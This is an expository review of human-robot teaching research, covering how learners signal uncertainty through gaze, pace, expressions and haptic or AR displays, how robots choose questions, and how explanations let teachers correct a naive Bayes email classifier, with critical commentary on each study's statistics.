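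| Carrier | What it can express | What it costs the teacher | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Which object the learner is considering, or that it needs help | Watching the learner's head | A look at an object can pass for an acknowledgement |
| Pauses and speed | How sure the learner is of its next action | Waiting | She may not connect the pace with confidence |
| Facial expression | A few broad states, such as surprise or success | Catching an expression that lasts a few seconds | One smile can have several causes |
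| Speech | Rules, reasons and open questions | Listening, though she can look elsewhere | Tone can suggest an emotion that nobody intended |
| Screen | Almost anything, including numbers and paths | Looking away from the robot | A flat picture hides errors in depth |
| Augmented reality (graphics laid over the wearer's view) | Paths and goals, drawn where they will happen | Wearing a headset and facing the robot | She misses whatever changes while she looks elsewhere |
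| Touch | An alert, or a few levels of one quantity | Little, if the signal is already under her hand | She may confuse neighbouring signals |

### Sophie's glances

Sophie, the simulated cook, looks for one second at the object of each candidate action, meaning any action whose value is within a fixed margin of the best one. In the online version of the game she has at most five candidates, so she can hesitate for up to five seconds.

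Thomaz put the game on the web and compared players who could give guidance to a Sophie that looked around in this way with players who could give guidance to one that didn't. The degrees of freedom imply 53 players in this comparison. She then worked out what share of each player's guidance came when Sophie had few candidates and what share came when she had many:

| When the guidance came | With gaze | Without gaze | One-tailed p |
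|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty (three candidates or fewer) | 79% | 85% | 0.015 |
| High uncertainty (three candidates or more) | 48% | 36% | 0.027 |

Each column adds up to more than 100% because moments with exactly three candidates count in both rows. This overlap is 27% with gaze and 21% without. After subtracting it, 21% of guidance with gaze came at moments with more than three candidates, compared with 15% without gaze. For moments with fewer than three, the figures are 52% with gaze and 64% without. The shift is still in the direction Thomaz predicted, but it is smaller at high-uncertainty moments than in the original figures.

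A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. Thomaz stated her prediction in advance, so using a one-tailed test is defensible. The more usual two-tailed test would give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.055, the second just above the conventional threshold.

It is also unclear whether players were reading the gaze. Sophie waited equally long before every action without gaze, but with it she waited longer when she had more candidate actions, which gave players more time to click at the moments when Thomaz hoped they would. The shares also depend on how often Sophie was uncertain. If the Sophie with gaze happened to face more open choices, more of the guidance would arrive at such moments even if players ignored her head.

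The experiment also does not show that gaze improved Sophie's learning. Guidance helped her learn, but for gaze, Thomaz reports only its effect on when people gave guidance. Better timing ought to help, since a hint narrows the choice more when there are five options than when there is one, but this is an inference.

### Getting help without explaining the problem

Junior, a robot about ten inches tall, used gaze to get help. It was learning what happens when it pokes or grasps objects placed in front of it by a person, and it could act only on an object in the centre of its camera's view. When it couldn't centre an object, it tilted its head up towards the person and down again. Thomaz and Cakmak turned this behaviour on for half of their 14 teachers and didn't tell them about it.

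Dealing with such a problem took teachers an average of 11.69 seconds beyond their normal pace with gaze and 13.57 seconds without, which is not a significant difference. Thomaz and Cakmak then removed one outlying teacher from the gaze group, which lowered the group's average to 5.93 seconds and made the difference significant. Judging by the degrees of freedom, that teacher accounted for 23 of the 97 problems in the analysis. The analysis treated every problem as a separate observation, although the problems came from only 12 people. The claim that gaze sped up recovery therefore depends heavily on whether this teacher belongs in the data.

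The teachers' behaviour is more persuasive. Without gaze, they sat waiting for Junior to act, and two sessions stopped until the experimenter reminded the teacher to centre the object. This never happened with gaze. Yet none of the teachers who saw the gaze could say exactly what had caused it. They thought Junior couldn't see the object or was confused, so they moved the object, which solved the problem.

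The people who misread Junior's glance were lucky partly because of the task, in which almost any reading of the glance led to the right response. Eight of the 17 people who taught the PR2 also misunderstood its gaze, and it didn't help them teach. They needed to know which sorting rule the robot was using, and they couldn't learn that by misreading its gaze.

### Faces and bodies

The robot Leonardo has more than 20 actuators in its face alone, so it can combine many cues. In Thomaz's experiment, people taught it the names of three coloured buttons, checked that it knew them, and had it switch them all on. In one version, Leonardo looked where people pointed, looked back at them afterwards, shrugged when it hadn't understood, and shifted its gaze and posture between actions. In the other, it stared straight ahead except to look at a button before pressing it or pointing to it, and it nodded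 or shook its head only in answer to a direct question. Thomaz analysed 18 of the 21 sessions, nine of each version, excluding two in which the robot malfunctioned and one in which the participant lost track of the task.

| | With nonverbal cues | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the task | 105 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Time in sessions with at most one error | 90 seconds | 82 seconds |
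| Time in sessions with two or more errors | 112 seconds | 293 seconds |
| Average number of errors | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Times people asked it to point to a button | 1.4 | 6.9 |

Most errors were failures of perception. Leonardo sometimes missed a pointing gesture or misheard a phrase, and unnoticed wrong labels caused trouble later. With the cues, someone who wanted to name the blue button could see that Leonardo was still looking at the red one, and would quickly point to the red one and name that instead. People also held a pointing gesture until Leonardo looked at the button, and dropped it when the robot looked back at them. This is the grounding that Clark and Brennan described in conversation. Without the cues, people had to test the robot by asking it to point, and the number of requests differed significantly (p = 0.015).

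The overall difference in time is not quite significant (p = 0.082). The larger difference, 112 seconds against 293, is significant (p = 0.008), but the averages imply that it compares six people with four. Dividing the sessions by number of errors is also risky because the cues may affect how many errors people make.

Cues like these take extra time when nothing goes wrong. In sessions with at most one error, naming the buttons took 41 seconds with cues and 25 without, because people who were not waiting for Leonardo's gaze pointed and talked faster. The delay is worth accepting if a robot often mishears, but not if it rarely does. The experiment can't show which cues were worth the extra time, since Thomaz switched them all on or off together.

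Thomaz also designed facial expressions for a version of Leonardo that explored by itself. At first the face continuously reflected the robot's overall state, but it stayed close to neutral nearly all the time. She replaced this with full expressions lasting two or three seconds. The robot looked surprised when it started to form a task around something new, and happy or sad when an attempt succeeded or failed. But it also looked happy when it received praise and when its teacher named a goal. If the teacher said "good" just as an attempt succeeded, she couldn't tell from the robot's face whether it had recognised its success or only heard her.

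Joost Broekens and Mohamed Chetouani have proposed computing a robot's emotional expressions from its learning errors, which would tie each expression to one quantity. In the simplest version, the robot looks happy in proportion to how far a result exceeds its prediction. When the corridor robot first steps from the near tile to the charger, it predicts 0 and receives 1, so the gap is 1. Its prediction then rises to 0.3, which makes the next gap 0.7 and the one after that 0.49. The robot therefore smiles most the first time and less as it learns the move, so a teacher who took the smile as a sign of competence would be misled.

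### Slowing down when unsure

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, used an agent's pace as the signal. A virtual dog learned to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" from reward and punishment. At every step, the program calculated the entropy of the dog's choice,

H = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a)

where p(a) is the probability, given the feedback so far, that action a is the best one. H is 0 when the dog is certain and about 0.69 when it is torn between two equally likely actions. The program then set the number of seconds per step:

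T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

A dog that is certain what to do takes a step about every half second, one undecided between two actions takes about 1.8 seconds, and one with no idea which of four directions to choose takes almost 2 seconds.

Sixty people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site each trained two dogs, drawn from four kinds: always fast (0.5 seconds per step), always slow (2 seconds), variable without explanation, and variable with an explanation that the pace depended on confidence. The variable dog was a good compromise, though Peng and colleagues conclude that it "dominates" the others. It learned in less time than the slow dog and in fewer steps than the fast one, but it did not differ significantly from the fast dog in time, from the slow dog in steps, or from either in how often training succeeded. It received about as much explicit feedback (rewards and punishments) as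 the fast dog.

Within a session, people gave explicit feedback on a larger share of the dog's slow steps than of its fast ones. As with Sophie, this may only be because they had more time. One participant found the slow steps less stressful because they left time to decide. A fair test for either learner would add an agent that pauses just as often but at random moments. If teachers responded equally well to that agent, the benefit would come from the extra time rather than from any information the pauses convey about the learner.

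Teachers of Huang and colleagues' virtual robot did just as well when its speed no longer showed its confidence. Extra time may also explain why this result differs, since these teachers chose each object themselves and could already take their time.

Explaining the pace had a limited effect. People who knew what the pace meant gave more explicit feedback, but their dogs did about the same on the other three measures. Among those with a preference, 73% preferred a constant-speed dog, mostly because they found it easier to predict or control. The variable-speed dog was more popular among people who had understood it (40% against 22%), but the difference is not statistically significant.

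It is also easy to read too much into the signal. Peng and colleagues point out that the dog can be certain about its next action without being certain about the task. In a long hallway, every task it is considering may require it to walk to the exit, so it moves at full speed even if it has no idea which task its teacher wants.

### Screens, headsets and wristbands

Watching a robot work takes no extra equipment, but people often misread what they see. In Habibian and colleagues' case study, 12 people physically corrected a robot arm that was learning to assemble a chair. With only its movements to go by, they misjudged which chair leg it was working on 35% of the time. In one case, the robot was reaching for the leftmost leg when its teacher "corrected" it towards the rightmost. Nobody made this mistake when the robot used explicit displays.

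One display was a screen beside the robot that showed a sphere at each point the robot planned to reach, green if the robot was confident and red if it wasn't. The other gave the same information through an augmented-reality headset, which showed the points in the room, and an inflatable wristband, which squeezed when the robot approached a point it was unsure about. To measure confidence, the robot trained several copies of its policy from different random starting points and measured how much they disagreed. Both displays led to more accurate assembly than movement alone, and the headset and wristband did better than the screen (p < 0.001). Since both displays gave the same information, this is good evidence that how it is delivered matters, but we can't tell whether the headset or the wristband made the difference.

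Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) tested an augmented reality headset and a haptic wristband, separately and together, in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*. Ten people used a joystick to steer a robot arm while it inferred which of several known goals they had in mind. They also played a game on a screen at right angles to the robot, so they couldn't watch both. The headset drew a path to each goal, which turned from grey to bright orange as the robot's confidence in that goal rose and vanished if the robot ruled it out. The wristband squeezed when the robot needed help and vibrated to indicate the kind of movement needed. For example, vibration at the top and bottom signalled that the robot needed a movement up or down.

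To decide when to use the wristband, the robot calculates how much its planned action could cost:

C(s) = Σ b(g) · [Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r)]

Here b(g) is the probability the robot gives to goal g, a_g is the best action for that goal, a_r is the action the robot plans to take, and Q_g is the value of an action if g is the goal. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup and doesn't know which of two shelves the cup should go on. From across the room, the same movement suits both shelves, so C is close to zero and the robot doesn't signal its uncertainty, which doesn't matter yet. Near the shelves, a path between them is bad for either goal, so C passes a threshold and the wristband squeezes.

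Mullen and colleagues found that people spent less time steering when they had both the headset and the wristband than in any other condition (p < 0.01). The headset alone, which they had expected to minimise steering time, made no significant difference compared with an ordinary screen (p = 0.55) or the wristband (p = 0.93). People also scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband. This is probably because a picture of what the robot has understood doesn't help someone who is looking away, and a squeeze signals when to look.

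Mullen and colleagues also report higher "teaching efficiency" with both devices, which they define as the robot's final belief in the right goal divided by the time spent steering. This measure goes up when people steer for less time, even if the robot learns no more. Several participants found the headset uncomfortable, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that a well-placed screen with a wristband might work as well. A designer should probably try that first, because it is cheaper and nobody has to wear a headset.

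### Touch where the hand already is

A teacher who guides a robot's arm by hand is already touching it, so the robot can signal through touch. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, wrapped the arm in a sleeve of plastic pouches that inflated where the robot was uncertain and deflated where it was confident. In a first test, with the sleeve on a fixed pipe, ten people could on average distinguish pressures that differed by about 11%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figure was 15.5%, and people spent about 25 seconds on each pair of pressures. That is far too slow for fine readings during a demonstration, so in practice a sleeve can convey "sure" and "unsure" and perhaps a level or two in between.

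This was enough for teaching. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues trained a robot on cleaning tasks but left out either the beginning or the end of each. Ten people guided it through the whole task once, tried to notice where it was uncertain, and then retaught only that part. They did this with the sleeve on the robot's arm, with the same kind of sleeve lying on the table, and with a percentage on a monitor. With the sleeve on the arm, they spent less time reteaching than in the other two conditions, and the robot's uncertainty fell further. They also identified the right part of the task more accurately than with the sleeve on the table, though not significantly more accurately than with the monitor. The table condition shows that touch has no special advantage if the teacher must let go of the robot to feel the signal.

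Location mattered again when the robot had three things to convey. In a mock welding task, it could need help with its distance from the table's edge, its height or its angle. One layout had a separate inflatable band for each, at different places along the arm. The other had three narrow rings side by side, one for each, and repeated the set at all three places. In a test without a robot, ten people identified the signals more accurately when the bands were far apart (96% versus 93%), but took three seconds longer.

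In the welding task itself, 12 people gave clearly better demonstrations with the rings side by side than with the bands apart, where they kept having to move their hands to find out what the robot needed. A designer who had relied on the accuracy test would have picked the wrong layout. Demonstrations improved about equally with the rings and the monitor, but people finished sooner with the rings and said they could focus better on the task. Eight people preferred the rings, four preferred the monitor, and nobody preferred the separated bands.

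### Saying it in words

A glance or squeeze can't convey that the learner has settled on shape but hasn't ruled out fill. Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner and Mirenzi and Admoni's table-setting robot put that kind of information into sentences. In both 2026 experiments, the statements that worked best addressed what the particular teacher had missed or misunderstood. Both experiments compared statements with other statements or with no statements, so they show that the choice of words matters but not that words work better than a picture.

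An earlier paper, *Task transparency in learning by demonstration* (dePalma, 2010), combined speech with gaze and pointing so that people could discuss the robot's version of a task with it and correct the goal it had learned. Some participants preferred the robot that allowed this.

A teacher can hear speech wherever she is looking, but she can't skim it. Habibian and colleagues cite a study by Struckmeier and colleagues in which short, focused remarks helped people find errors in a robot's policy better than longer explanations did. They also cite work by Yamada and Komatsu in which well-designed artificial sounds conveyed a robot's internal state better than speech did. A beep may be better for a message as simple as "I'm stuck", and a sentence is worth listening to only if it conveys something a beep can't.

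### When to explain the signal

An unexplained cue is enough when most ways of reading it lead the teacher to do the right thing. Junior's glance meets this condition, and so do pauses before uncertain actions, because they give even a teacher who doesn't notice them more time to help.

The designer should explain a signal if the right response depends on its content, as it did with the PR2, or if the obvious reading is wrong. Peng and colleagues' trainers could have benefited from a warning that a fast dog knows its next step but may not know the task. The designer should also explain the absence of a signal when it matters. A deflated sleeve means the robot is confident, but a teacher could easily think it means the robot is correct. One or two sentences before the lesson would usually be enough, although the results with the dog suggest that an explanation alone won't make the learner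 learn faster.

Most of the remaining choices should depend on where the teacher is looking and what her hands are doing. If she is holding the robot, the signal should be under her hand. If she is likely to be doing something else, she needs an alert she will notice while doing it and a display that shows the details when she turns round. Before building either, the designer can show the signal to a few people and ask what they think it means. The eight people who misread the PR2's gaze said it made the robot easier to understand, so asking them whether they liked it would not have revealed the misreading.

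## Letting the learner ask questions

When a learner asks "Is a small green circle one of these?", the answer gives it a label, and the question shows the teacher that the learner hasn't worked out whether colour matters. A question is therefore a learner signal, and unlike a glance or an inflated sleeve, it also makes clear what the teacher should do next. In active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to ask about, the algorithm usually picks the question whose answer should teach it most. It doesn't account for what the teacher might infer from the question or whether she wants to be asked.

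### Choosing a question by counting votes

One common method, query by committee, keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and lets each rule vote on possible new examples. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz illustrate this kind of learning in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* with a robot learning the concept "red" from paper shapes that differ in colour, shape and size. The teacher shows it a small red circle and says that it counts. Seven rules now fit: the shape must be red, small, a circle, any two of these, or all three.

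| Possible question | Rules that vote yes | Rules that vote no | Average vote (yes = +1, no = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small green circle | 3 | 4 | −0.14 |
| Small green square | 1 | 6 | −0.71 |
| Large green square | 0 | 7 | −1 |

The learner asks about the example with the average closest to zero, because its rules disagree most about that one. Asking about a large green square would be pointless, since every rule already rejects it. If the learner asks about the small green circle and the teacher says no, the three rules that don't require red drop out. The learner can then ask about a large red circle, which splits the remaining four rules evenly, and a yes leaves only "red" and "red circle". The teacher's answer about a small red square then shows which of the two is right.

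A teacher who followed all three questions could notice that the learner stopped varying the colour after her first answer and conclude that it had settled on red. She would learn much less from only one question.

### Questions that teachers didn't recognise

Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tried this method on the robot Simon, which was learning arrangements of two paper shapes, such as a "snowman" with a small circle above a large one. Simon couldn't yet speak or move the shapes, so it asked with gestures. For example, it asked the teacher to put a small red circle at the bottom by pointing at the lower shape, looking towards the small circles and lighting up its ears in red. When somebody tested it, Simon shrugged if it was unsure.

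Nine people took part in this pilot study. Seven taught the version of Simon that asked questions, but five of them didn't realise that the gestures were questions. Some people thought, for example, that red ears meant Simon was angry.

| | People | Accuracy | Time for all four concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Taught a Simon that asked none | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
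| Misread the questions | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

Accuracy here is the F1 score, which is high only if the learner accepts most of the right arrangements and few wrong ones. The groups are far too small for statistical significance, and one of the two people who understood the questions only began to do so at the third concept. Still, the people who misread Simon gave it more examples that taught it nothing (30%, compared with 16% from those who got no questions). Chao and colleagues suggest that these teachers stopped keeping track of the lesson because Simon seemed to be doing it for them.

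The one person who answered Simon's questions from the start taught it all four concepts perfectly and was rightly confident of this. But when Simon stopped asking questions, he became sceptical and tested it repeatedly. The other person who understood sometimes wanted to "disobey" Simon and sometimes "gave in" out of "pity". Both wanted more control over the lesson.

### Twenty-four people and four ways of asking

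Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, gave Simon a voice, so that it could ask for "a large pink circle" in words. They had 24 people teach it four concepts, with a different rule for asking questions each time:

- **None:** Simon never asked.
- **Constant:** Simon asked after every example.
- **Conditional:** Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of the possible arrangements would teach it nothing.
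- **Invited:** Simon asked only when the teacher said "Simon, do you have any questions?"

Nobody had to do what Simon requested. The sessions without questions are the 24 lessons with the physical Simon described earlier.

| | None | Constant | Conditional | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (F1) | 78% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| People who singled out the rule | 6 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Labelled examples they needed | 10.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
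| Length of session, in minutes | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Questions per session | 0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy as the teacher estimated it | 88% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Questions clearly improved learning, and the three ways of asking didn't differ significantly. The gain in speed is probably larger than the table shows, because the figure of 10.7 examples covers only the six people who succeeded without questions. Sessions were not significantly shorter, because people kept teaching after Simon had finished learning.

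Every teacher started with a learner that asked no questions, and each way of asking was always paired with the same concept, so practice and the choice of concept may account for part of the improvement. But they are unlikely to explain a rise from six successful teachers to at least 20.

Constant questions annoyed some people. One "lost track of what I was trying to teach", and another "turned my brain off", though a third was pleased not to have to think. Amershi and colleagues conclude that constant questions damaged people's mental model of the learner, and mention similar complaints about a film recommendation system. The averages don't support a conclusion that strong. People rated their idea of what Simon knew as clearer with constant questions than with none (5.1 against 4.1 out of 7, a difference just short of statistical significance), and their estimates of Simon's accuracy were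 closer to the truth.

When the learner could not ask questions, people overestimated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points (the mental model discrepancy), which could make them stop teaching too early. When it could ask questions, they underestimated its accuracy by between 4 and 6 points. Part of this underestimate was unavoidable, because nobody can overestimate a learner that is already 100% accurate.

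Constant questions made people feel less in charge. On a scale from 1 (they had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), they rated the balance of control at 4.5, significantly closer to Simon's end than with any other way of asking. Conditional questions gave almost the same accuracy with fewer than half as many interruptions, but some people found their timing random. When Cakmak and colleagues asked people to choose between conditional and invited questions, two thirds chose invited questions. However, a teacher can forget to invite questions, and then the learner asks none.

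People answered 79% of Simon's questions when it asked constantly, 69% when it asked conditionally and 66% when they had invited the questions. Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to answer a larger share when Simon asked fewer. Simon could request only one new shape at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to reach a useful arrangement and learned nothing from the first. Such requests made up 7% of its constant questions and 26% of its conditional ones, and people mostly noticed and ignored them. Of the questions Simon would have learned from, people answered 84% when it asked constantly and 87% when it asked conditionally. Pointless questions seem to have put teachers off, and a designer can fix that without changing how often the learner asks.

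### Who should choose the next example

The argument for letting the learner choose the examples is that it can calculate where its remaining rules disagree, while a person has to remember everything she has shown it. Simon had only 552 possible arrangements to learn about, but most people still left gaps when they chose all the examples.

But the teacher knows the right answer, so one of her examples can replace several questions, as with the threshold on a line. If she follows the small red circle with a large red square, she eliminates every rule except "red", which took the learner three questions. She is also better placed to begin the lesson. In the pilot study, a person could start by building a house, whereas a learner that asked about arrangements at random would need about 60 questions, on average, before it got a yes, because only eight of the 552 arrangements were houses.

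The teacher should therefore choose the examples at the start, when right examples are rare and she knows which features don't matter. The learner's questions are more valuable later, when the remaining gaps are hard for her to remember, or if she doesn't know how the learner works. Cakmak and colleagues recommend invited questions for expert teachers and conditional ones for beginners, who are more likely to give useless examples without noticing.

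In a later experiment with a simulated Simon, ten people showed it one correct example, then another with every irrelevant feature changed, and then invited questions until it had none left. Their lessons were close to the best possible. Ten others, who could invite questions but had no such plan, gave significantly less informative examples.

### Labels, demonstrations and features

So far Simon had asked only for labels, but a robot learning a movement can ask for other things. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three kinds of question. In a label question, the robot performs the movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration question, it moves its arm to a new starting position and asks the teacher to show it the task from there. In a feature question, it asks about the task in general, such as whether a bottle has to start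 at a particular angle.

To see what people ask, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people videos of four tasks and encouraged them to ask anything before trying the tasks themselves. They asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were about features, 14% were requests for a label and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Four fifths of the questions needed only a yes or no answer. People often clarified a question with their hands, for example by gripping a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can also use movement to ask about a feature that is hard to name, such as the rotation of its wrist.

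Eighteen other people then taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink, and answered two questions about each task.

| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who found it the smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who found it the easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Seconds Simon took to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds the teacher took to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

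Only the ranking for smartness is statistically significant. Each kind of question always went with the same task, so the tasks may have influenced the rankings. Cakmak and Thomaz also wrote the questions in advance instead of having a learning algorithm choose them, so the experiment can't show which kind teaches a robot most. They recommend using mainly feature questions, but acknowledge that these are the hardest for a robot to generate in a form people understand. A few people needed a feature question repeated.

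A yes-or-no answer can also leave out something important. One teacher approved Simon's way of pouring cereal but explained in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Simon might have learned this if it could understand answers like "it depends."

Demonstration questions take the teacher longest to answer, but they can steer her towards examples she wouldn't have thought of. Simon asked people to show it how to add salt from high above the bowl, far from where their own demonstrations began. Label questions can go even further. Simon used one to show people a valid way of pouring cereal that none of them had demonstrated, probably because its arm was difficult to push into that position by hand. Both kinds of question can help even if the teacher doesn't notice that her demonstrations are too similar.

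### Questions that people can answer

The question an algorithm rates highest can be impossible for a teacher to answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 metres per second. To halve the possibilities, it asks whether the teacher prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but she can't tell the difference. They prove that a popular method of choosing questions, which aims to eliminate as many candidate goals as possible, gives its highest score to a question with two identical options.

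Their alternative is to maximise the information that the robot expects to gain:

I = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | θ, Q)]

Here Q is the question, q is the answer and θ is the teacher's goal. H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for the virtual dog's walking speed, here in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer. The second is how uncertain she would be about her own answer, averaged over the goals she might have.

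When the robot considers both answers equally likely, the first term is 1 bit. If the teacher would then pick the option that suits her goal 90% of the time, the second term is 0.47 and the question yields 0.53 bits. If the options are so similar that she would pick correctly only 60% of the time, it yields 0.03 bits. The formula therefore favours easy questions without a separate rule for easiness. In simulations, the robot also learned faster with such questions, and people who taught a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, found them easier to answer.

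Bıyık and colleagues also use the formula to decide when the robot should stop asking questions. The designer gives each question a penalty, for example for the teacher's time, and the robot stops when no question is useful enough to outweigh its penalty. It should probably tell the teacher why it has stopped, given how sceptical one of Simon's teachers became when the questions ended.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

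Even an easy question can mislead the teacher about what the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows it should stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a path that stays close to the table and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The robot learns from the answer which height the teacher prefers, but she will think it doesn't know whether to stack the dishes either.

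A language model that asks a user to choose between two drafts could mislead her in the same way. If one draft is short and formal and the other is long and chatty, she can't tell that the model has already settled on the length and is asking only about the tone.

A robot that cared only about showing what it knew could stack the dishes both times and vary the height along the way. But if both paths had the same average height, her answer would teach it nothing. Habibian and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the question that maximises a sum:

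I(θ; q | Q) + λ · b(z\*)

The first term is the information the robot gains, as in Bıyık and colleagues' formula. In the second term, z\* summarises what the robot has learned, and b(z\*) is the probability the teacher would assign to this summary after seeing the question. The designer sets λ, the weight on informing the teacher, and when λ is zero the robot chooses questions based only on its own learning.

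To estimate b(z\*), the robot assumes that people expect its questions to resemble what it has learned. It describes its current behaviour by the average and the spread (standard deviation) of each feature, and does the same for the paths in the question. The match is

exp(−d²)

where d is the distance between the two descriptions. Suppose that the robot's stacking error has an average of 0 and a spread of 0, while its carrying height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. A question with heights of 0.2 and 0.8 that stacks the dishes both times matches exactly and scores 1. If one path has a stacking error of 1, the average and the spread of that feature both rise to 0.5, so d² is 0.5 and the score drops to 0.61. The scores multiply over the questions that the teacher remembers, so three misleading questions of this kind would score only 0.22. The question that matches exactly also asks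 about two clearly different heights, so it informs both sides.

As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, and its questions gradually shift toward showing what it knows. Habibian and colleagues prove this for a teacher who answers consistently and doesn't change her mind. They suggest starting with λ = 1. In their simulations, a person had to remember about three questions to get an accurate picture of the robot.

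The researchers first showed 50 people online videos of a robot's questions, chosen only to reveal what it knew, and people could tell which preferences it was unsure about. Ten others then taught a Fetch robot three tasks, once with purely informative questions and once with questions chosen by the combined formula. They saw no significant difference in how well the robot learned, but rated the combined questions as easier and more revealing. As in Huang and colleagues' online study, the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these ratings, because they use 78 degrees of freedom for ten people.

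A second group of ten provided more practical evidence. In one task, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 informative questions, people were unsure whether it had learned anything, including the preferences it had learned. After 12 combined questions, they correctly identified the cup as the problem. In the other task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions, but with informative questions, people never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all 12. With combined questions, they stopped after about six.

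Questions confused some participants when each option got a different thing right, such as when one path was at the correct height and another stacked the dishes. Habibian and colleagues suspect that a question meant to gather information should vary only one preference, even if a question meant to reveal what the robot knows can vary several.

Neither experiment with the Fetch included a robot that asked purely informative questions and showed what it had learned on a screen. That might work as well as combined questions, and the robot could then ask whatever would teach it most. Combined questions have the advantage that the teacher has to look at them anyway to answer.

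## Explaining predictions and accepting corrections

A teacher who tells a learner that its prediction is wrong still doesn't know what caused the mistake. Here, an explanation means the features or examples that drove a prediction. If an email program shows that it filed a message under hockey because the message mentions Dave, the teacher can correct the reason as well as the folder. She may then need to label fewer messages, but her correction also affects messages she isn't looking at.

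### One correction, three changed predictions

*Naive Bayes* is a simple text classifier that compares how common each word of a message is in each folder. It is naive because it treats every word as separate evidence. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, used it in an email program called EluciDebug, partly because a program can show a user every step of the calculation. The probability that message d belongs in folder c is

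Pr(c | d) ∝ Pr(c) · Π Pr(w | c)

where Pr(c) is the folder's share of the training messages and the product runs over the words w in the message. The probability of each word is

Pr(w | c) = (F + p) / Σ(F + p)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The extra count p, normally 1, stops a word that is new to the folder from reducing the whole product to zero. The sum runs over all the words the classifier uses. In EluciDebug, the teacher changes p by dragging a bar up or down.

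Suppose the two folders are the same size and the classifier uses ten words, with these values of F + p:

| Word | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Dave | 8 | 1 |
| pitcher | 2 | 6 |
| team | 3 | 5 |
| player | 6 | 7 |
| Six other words | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Dave happens to have written most of the early hockey messages. When he writes about a pitcher, the odds are 8 × 2 for hockey against 1 × 6 for baseball, so the classifier gives hockey 73%. The teacher sees that his name is the reason and drags its hockey bar down until the count is 1, the same as for baseball. The message moves to baseball, where it belongs. But other predictions move too:

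| Words in the message | Right folder | Hockey before | Hockey after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave, pitcher | Baseball | 73% | 33% |
| Dave, team | Hockey | 83% | 47% |
| player | Baseball | 46% | 51% |

In the second message, Dave's name was the only clue that pointed to hockey. The third message doesn't mention him, but its prediction still changes because the word probabilities in a folder have to add up to 1. Taking 7 off Dave's count cuts the hockey total from 40 to 33, which makes every other word about 21% more probable there. With thousands of words, this second effect would be tiny, but the effect on Dave's other messages would remain.

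So one sensible correction has fixed one prediction and broken two. Kulesza and colleagues knew that people's corrections had made earlier systems worse, and designed EluciDebug to show such changes. It puts a grey background behind every message whose predicted folder has just changed, marks rises and falls in confidence with arrows, and lets people undo as many corrections as they like.

### What people want to correct

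Before anyone built such a program, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, asked what people would tell a classifier if they could tell it anything. They gave 13 students a large table, some pens and printed emails from the energy company Enron. Each printout showed the folder a program had chosen and one of three kinds of explanation:

- **Rule:** the rule that decided the folder, such as "it's from this sender".
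- **Keywords:** up to five words that counted for the folder, and up to five that counted against it.
- **Similarity:** the training email that had done most to raise the score, with the important shared words highlighted.

Stumpf and colleagues classified roughly 500 remarks of all kinds. Of these, 17% showed that the student understood the explanation and 8% showed confusion. Rules drew three times as many remarks showing understanding as either alternative, and less than a tenth as many showing confusion. The algorithm behind the rules was also more accurate (75% against 60%), so some of the rules may have been easier to follow because they made more sense. The list of words that counted against a folder struck people as counter-intuitive.

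The students willingly suggested changes that went well beyond adjusting a word's weight, including new features, combinations of features and different ways of learning. Existing algorithms couldn't use much of this feedback. The program had made all its predictions before the study began, so the study shows what people want to correct but not whether their corrections would have helped.

*Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) then explored an interface built around questions about why the program had sorted messages as it did. People could respond by changing a word's weight, but according to the 2015 paper, they struggled to work out which words to adjust and how one part of the system affected another. Even in the Dave example, which has only ten words, it would be hard to guess that a message about a "player" would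 move.

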